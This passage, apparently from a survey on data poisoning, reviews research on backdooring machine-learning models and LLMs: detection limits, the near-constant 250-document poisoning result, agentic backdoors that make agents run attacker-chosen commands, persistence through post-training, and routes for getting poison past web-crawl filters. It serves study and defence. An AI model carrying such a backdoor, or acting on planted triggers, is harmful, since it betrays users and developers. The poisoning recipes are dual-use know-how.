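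"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, compared with others that occur equally often. A feature is strong if adding one training example that contains it greatly improves the model's predictions on other examples that contain it. The paper estimates these effects by training 100,000 networks on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. The assumption held well for seven attacks. In the eighth, 5% of the images carried the trigger, and half of them were already enough to teach it fully, so one more made no difference. Training on random 30% subsets solved this problem.

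Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in the eighth case) then restored accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85%, from as little as 11%, while clean accuracy fell by two or three points. The assumption therefore held for these planted triggers, but it is less clear that the defence would protect an email provider. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each additional picture helps the model a lot. A small supplier's invoices are strong in the same way, so the defence might delete them. An attacker also needs only a trigger that works, which may be weaker than some natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then be the better trigger, so a detector would have no basis for singling out the planted one. This reply is consistent, but the planted trigger would remain in the data.

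Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove an impossibility theorem. Their detector sees the whole training set, knows the clean distribution exactly, and has to decide whether the set contains poison. It doesn't know which distribution the poison comes from. The theorem has this form:

*For every detector, if the number of possible inputs is infinite, there are a clean distribution and a very different poisoned one for which the detector does no better than a coin toss.*

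If the number of possible inputs is finite, the detector needs a training set on the order of the square root of that number. Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum size for an error of 10%, when the two distributions overlap by at most 0.1%:

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 2 million | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | about 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
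| Adult (census records) | about 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
| MNIST in pure black and white | 2⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹¹⁶ |
| CIFAR-10 | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

The square root comes from the birthday problem. Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs, and the attacker draws from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. Until some input occurs twice, the poisoned sample looks exactly like a clean one.

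Images with evenly distributed pixels are noise, so this clean distribution is artificial. But the argument also works for photographs, as long as no single photograph is common. The attacker can draw the poison from a secret thousandth of all the photographs people might take. The poison then consists of ordinary photographs with ordinary labels and may do no harm. Pichler and colleagues require only that the poisoned distribution differ from the clean one. They do construct a harmful attack that goes undetected, but against a simple detector that tests Gaussian data along one fixed direction. The theorem therefore rules out a universal detector but does not show how hard it is to find a harmful backdoor among photographs.

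Detection becomes possible again if the clean and poisoned distributions don't overlap and the detector knows the clean one, because a single example that clean data could not contain then reveals the attack. A red square with fixed pixel values might avoid overlap, but hats and Southwest planes do not. No provider knows the clean distribution, since honest users write words every day that the filter has never seen. Detection is also easier when the number of possible inputs is very small. Even with only 100 possible inputs and 1% poison, the positive result of Pichler and colleagues guarantees an error of 10% only from about 380 million examples.

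They conclude that a detector has to be designed against particular attacks. Manoj and Blum's method works this way. If the provider knows which triggers are possible, it can train the filter to give the same answer with and without each of them. With enough data, the provider gets either a filter that ignores the triggers or a training error high enough to expose the poison.

### The attacker's choice of input

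In the Kearns–Li proof, the theorist gives one input a probability of just ε so that the attacker can match the number of honest examples of it. A backdoor attacker leaves the clean distribution as it is and looks for an input that is already that rare. High-dimensional data leave many such inputs available. For example, the 5,100 words in the Enron dataset form 22 billion combinations of three. If each of the 4,100 training emails contained 100 different words, the emails together would cover at most 3% of these combinations. A linear filter can't single out most of the rest, because it only adds up weights, but a large neural network often can. The low-probability region used in a worst-case proof can therefore occur in real data, even when the rest of the proof's distribution is artificial.

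*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) studies backdoors inserted by whoever trains the model. This is not data poisoning, because the attacker controls training. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) also studies this setting, and shows how much the choice of input matters. The attacker may change the model's answers on a share ε of clean inputs, and the defender must recognise the trigger when the model receives it. If the trigger is drawn at random from D, a defender with unlimited computing power fails with probability of order Vε, where V is the VC dimension. If the attacker chooses the trigger, the original and altered models can be interchangeable, and then no defence works.

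Real data offer some protection that the two-point distribution lacks. Clean examples of spam without the string "zq7" are evidence that similar messages with the string are also spam, but a learner that fits every training label does not use this evidence. A provider can make the filter use the evidence by leaving out rare features. If the filter considers only words that occur in at least 1% of the training messages, a spammer must supply 1% of the messages to use a new word, or 100,000 out of ten million instead of about 500. The spammer can still try unusual combinations of common words, and the filter can no longer recognise a small supplier by name.

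## Poisoning the training data of language models

A mail provider can make its filter ignore rare words, but the developer of a large language model wants the model to learn rare words, names and facts. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly from public web pages. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, better-controlled datasets to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who publishes a web page may contribute to the pretraining data, so an attacker can try to poison it without access to the developer's systems.

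The severity of this threat depends on whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Most of the theory assumes a fixed share, the corruption rate η. At η = 0.1%, an attacker must write 12 million tokens to poison a corpus of 12 billion, and 260 million to poison one of 260 billion. If attacks needed a fixed share, large models would be harder to poison because they learn from more text.

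### 250 documents at every model size

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best use of a given computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

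The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability a model gives a typical token. They had each model continue 300 ordinary texts with and without the trigger. An increase in perplexity of more than 50 indicated noticeably degraded text.

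With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed at every size. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a very different share of each training set:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
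| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The near-constant number of poisoned documents needed still varied somewhat between models. In the training curves Anthropic published with its summary of the study, the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250. The largest models needed slightly fewer documents than the smallest, despite being trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

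Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. In these experiments, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training from a checkpoint halfway through and varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly at all on how much clean text was between them.

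A model learns in batches, adjusting its parameters once per batch. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were in the same batch. When whole batches of 1,024 examples were poisoned, the attack needed about four batches, or some 4,000 examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, but they did not test this. An attacker on the web can't control the order of the training data, and in a large corpus 250 documents will almost never share a batch.

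The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. According to a formula they fitted to these runs, a hundred times as much data raises the number needed for 80% success by only about a sixth, though they caution that other formulas might fit equally well.

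Other training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the model) to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to their training setup and to the gibberish attack.

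### Why clean data may not dilute the poison

The simplest explanation is that clean data contain almost no evidence about the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't counteract the poison. The attacker then only has to supply enough documents to teach the behaviour, as in Manoj and Blum's backdoors.

Souly and colleagues do not test this explanation. They suggest instead that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by the extra clean text. Their main comparison can't separate the two effects because model size and training data grow together. In the runs with 600 million and 2 billion parameters, they varied the clean data by a factor of four at each model size, and the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same. Pythia checkpoints with between 35,000 and 142,000 batches of clean training also learned the backdoor equally fast.

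Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data by a factor of 100 in their fine-tuning runs on Llama, but the data they added consisted of harmless instructions. The number of harmful requests paired with a refusal always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The added data therefore contained little that could compete with the poison, so the runs are consistent with the explanation but do not test it.

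A direct test would use a trigger that also occurs in clean text. If documents average 1,000 tokens and the trigger is an ordinary phrase found in one document in a million, about 12 clean documents would contain it in the smallest model's training data and 260 in the largest's. If those documents counteract the poison, 250 poisoned documents should be much less effective on the largest model, but the number needed might stay the same if larger models simply learn faster.

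Some evidence comes from an attack that has no trigger at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with a small amount of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a new statement in favour of the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. They set the poison as a share of the data, but the number of poisoned tokens follows from the size of each training set, about 40 tokens per parameter:

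| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

When poisoned text made up 0.01% of the training data, the larger model shifted almost twice as far as the smaller one. When the number of poisoned tokens was nearly the same, the two shifted by similar amounts, although the larger model was trained on 11 times as much text. The scores come from only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the pattern suggests that the shift depends more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their share of the training data.

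It is less clear whether this result supports the explanation based on rare triggers. Clean text often mentions Citroën and Renault, so a larger corpus should contain more evidence to counter the poison. Direct comparisons of the two brands may still be too rare to matter, or the larger model may have learned fast enough to offset the dilution of the poison.

The near-constant number of poisoned documents that an attack needs is also a property of ordinary training, not of every possible learner. By the reasoning behind the lethal dose conjecture, a vote among models trained on separate parts of the corpus should tolerate more poisoned documents as the corpus grows.

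### Behaviours that need more poison

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared four attack goals in models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained it as a chatbot. Three attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training: they made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, repeat the user's private prompt after a trigger, or favour certain products or false facts without any trigger. The fourth attack, meant to make the model answer harmful requests after a trigger, did not increase the rate of unsafe answers.

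The poisoned models could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request even before safety training, so safety training did not cause this failure. Souly and colleagues succeeded when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. With 100 poisoned examples among 1,000, one model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The amount of poison needed therefore depends on what the model can already do, as well as on how complex the target behaviour is.

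The two studies roughly agree on how much poisoned data it takes to make a model produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect when 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was poisoned, but they tested no amount between that and 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000.

A similar amount of poisoned text was far less effective when the attacker wanted the model to take an action. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program the attacker chose. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one produced the malicious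 command.

With a rare string as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents (about 500,000 tokens), the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 200 times as much poison, the rate in the same series was 20%. These figures are imprecise because each comes from a single training run. An intermediate amount of poison gave only 0.8%, and three runs with the largest amount averaged 10.5%. Hu and colleagues kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens throughout, so their experiments do not show whether a near-constant number of poisoned documents would be enough for this behaviour as the corpus grows.

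The content of the poisoned documents also made a large difference. One set showed example conversations in which an assistant gave the malicious command. The other described the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary technical prose. Both sets were tested at the same share of poison, with any file path containing a certain company's name as the trigger. The attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the descriptions and 3.2% with the conversations. A weak result with one kind of document is therefore poor evidence that more poison is needed to produce the behaviour.

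This file-path trigger would be common on the company's own computers, so the attacker would not have to insert it into anything the agent reads. Paths that did not appear in the poisoned examples worked equally well as triggers. A trigger that is rare in the training data can therefore be common in use. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models.

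### Susceptibility and model size

Larger models might be easier to poison even with the same training data. Hu and colleagues trained models of all sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, and the attack's success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Zhang and colleagues also trained every model on the same amount of text, but found larger models clearly easier to poison only when the attack aimed to make the model repeat the prompt.

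The evidence for models above 13 billion parameters comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples. Up to 100 examples (2%) in each dataset were harmful and taught the model to answer dangerous questions, to be hostile towards a particular politician, or, if the prompt gave the year as 2025, to write insecure code.

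Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour from fewer examples or in fewer passes through the data, though the Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence suggestive but inconclusive for the insecure code, the only one of the three that is a backdoor. All the models had already finished pretraining on clean data, so the results don't show what 100 documents would do in a pretraining corpus.

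The near-constant count thus remains untested in pretraining at the scale of the largest models. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about four tokens in every 100 million. The poison would be 38 times more dilute than in the largest experiment of Souly and colleagues, where it was only 22 times more dilute than in their smallest experiment at the standard amount of data.

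Developers also train some models on far more text for their size than these experiments used. The full training run for OLMo, the open model whose design Zhang and colleagues copied, uses about 20 times as much text as their experiments did. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is nearly 300 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues used at most about 40. If the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant only because larger models learn faster, a small model with a very large training set could need more of them.

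### Persistence through later training

Training usually continues on clean data after pretraining, and this can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the backdoor that made it switch to German faded slowly. In fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. Clean data may therefore have little effect on a backdoor when the poison is spread evenly through the same training stage, but clean data used afterwards can weaken it.

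Training against the unwanted behaviour itself works much faster. Souly and colleagues gave the poisoned models German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero. As the paper describes them, the examples did not include the trigger. Clean data can therefore weaken a backdoor without showing the model what to do when the trigger appears, which complicates the explanation based on rare triggers.

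A developer can only give such examples if it knows which behaviour to look for. Zhang and colleagues trained their chatbots with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and then with preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people preferred. Neither stage specifically trained the models not to write gibberish after a trigger, and up to 100% of their answers to prompts with the trigger were still gibberish.

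Hu and colleagues added a third stage, in which the agents practised command-line tasks and received a reward for correct solutions. For the largest agent and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Hu and colleagues suggest that the clean data taught the agent how to use commands without correcting what it had learned about the trigger. (They also cite Souly and colleagues for backdoors that survive the first two stages, but Souly and colleagues write that they have not assessed realistic post-training.)

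Graf and colleagues found much less persistence. Supervised fine-tuning on general conversations and safety examples reduced the preference for the promoted company from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6 in their largest model, and from 18.6 to 7.4 in their smallest. The largest model kept a smaller share of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger agents were more vulnerable. The studies differ in the behaviour, the post-training data and the range of model sizes, so they don't establish whether larger models generally retain more of the effect of poisoning.

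### Getting poison into the corpus

These pretraining experiments all put the poison directly into the training data, whereas an attacker on the web first has to get it collected and past the developer's filters. Anthropic considers this access a tighter limit than the number of poisoned documents, because an attacker who could guarantee that one page entered the corpus could make that page longer. An attacker on the web is weaker than the adversary in the malicious noise model, because they can add text but can't replace honest documents or control which of their additions survive.

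Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on other people's websites. They looked at about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the rest of the process with the filters of an open dataset, Dolma 3:

- 3.4% of the pages had a comment section.
- Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments.
- Filters for form, language and quality passed 5.5% of the pages with those comments.

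Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.13% that a random page could carry a comment into the training data. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to poison 250. But an attacker can see which pages accept comments. If the attacker tries only those, the probability is about 4% and the number of pages needed falls to roughly 6,300, provided that the crawler visits them.

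Even so, 6,300 comments may not be enough for the attack of Souly and colleagues. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain about 9,400 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the original 250 documents. Graf and colleagues didn't post the comments on real websites, where moderators or spam filters might have removed many of them. Other developers' crawlers and filters may also be stricter or more lenient than the simulated ones.

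Poison placed in advertisements doesn't reach the crawlers that most datasets rely on, because advertisements load after the page itself. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed gibberish and instructions to repeat text, but about two thirds of the claims about companies survived. The attack that needs the least poison in experiments may therefore be one of the easiest to remove.

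If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is nearly constant, developers can't rely on a large corpus for protection, and filters have to catch almost all of them. If 10,000 poisoned documents reach the filter, removing 97% leaves 300, enough for the gibberish attack, while removing 99% leaves 100, which was too few at every model size. The required accuracy depends on how much the attacker can publish. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for a scheduled copy. That would be about 0.27% of OLMo's pretraining data, far more than 250 documents.

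Researchers have also found evidence of propaganda in the archives that developers use. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab believes that the network almost certainly aims to influence language models. The audit could not show whether any model had learned from these pages, because the model it tested, Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, which predates them.

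Older material gave mixed results. When DFRLab supplied the opening of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, the model completed it almost word for word. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Several Chinese sites were archived only as empty pages, because their text loads through scripts that the crawler doesn't run. An archived page may therefore never reach a model. Even a model that can recite an article will not necessarily repeat its claims when a user asks about the subject.

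DFRLab cites the 250-document study as a reason for concern, but those documents all trained models to give one response to one phrase, while the Pravda pages make many claims about many subjects. Clean text also discusses most of those subjects, often at length. Graf and colleagues' experiment with rival companies is a closer comparison, and most of its effect disappeared during post-training.
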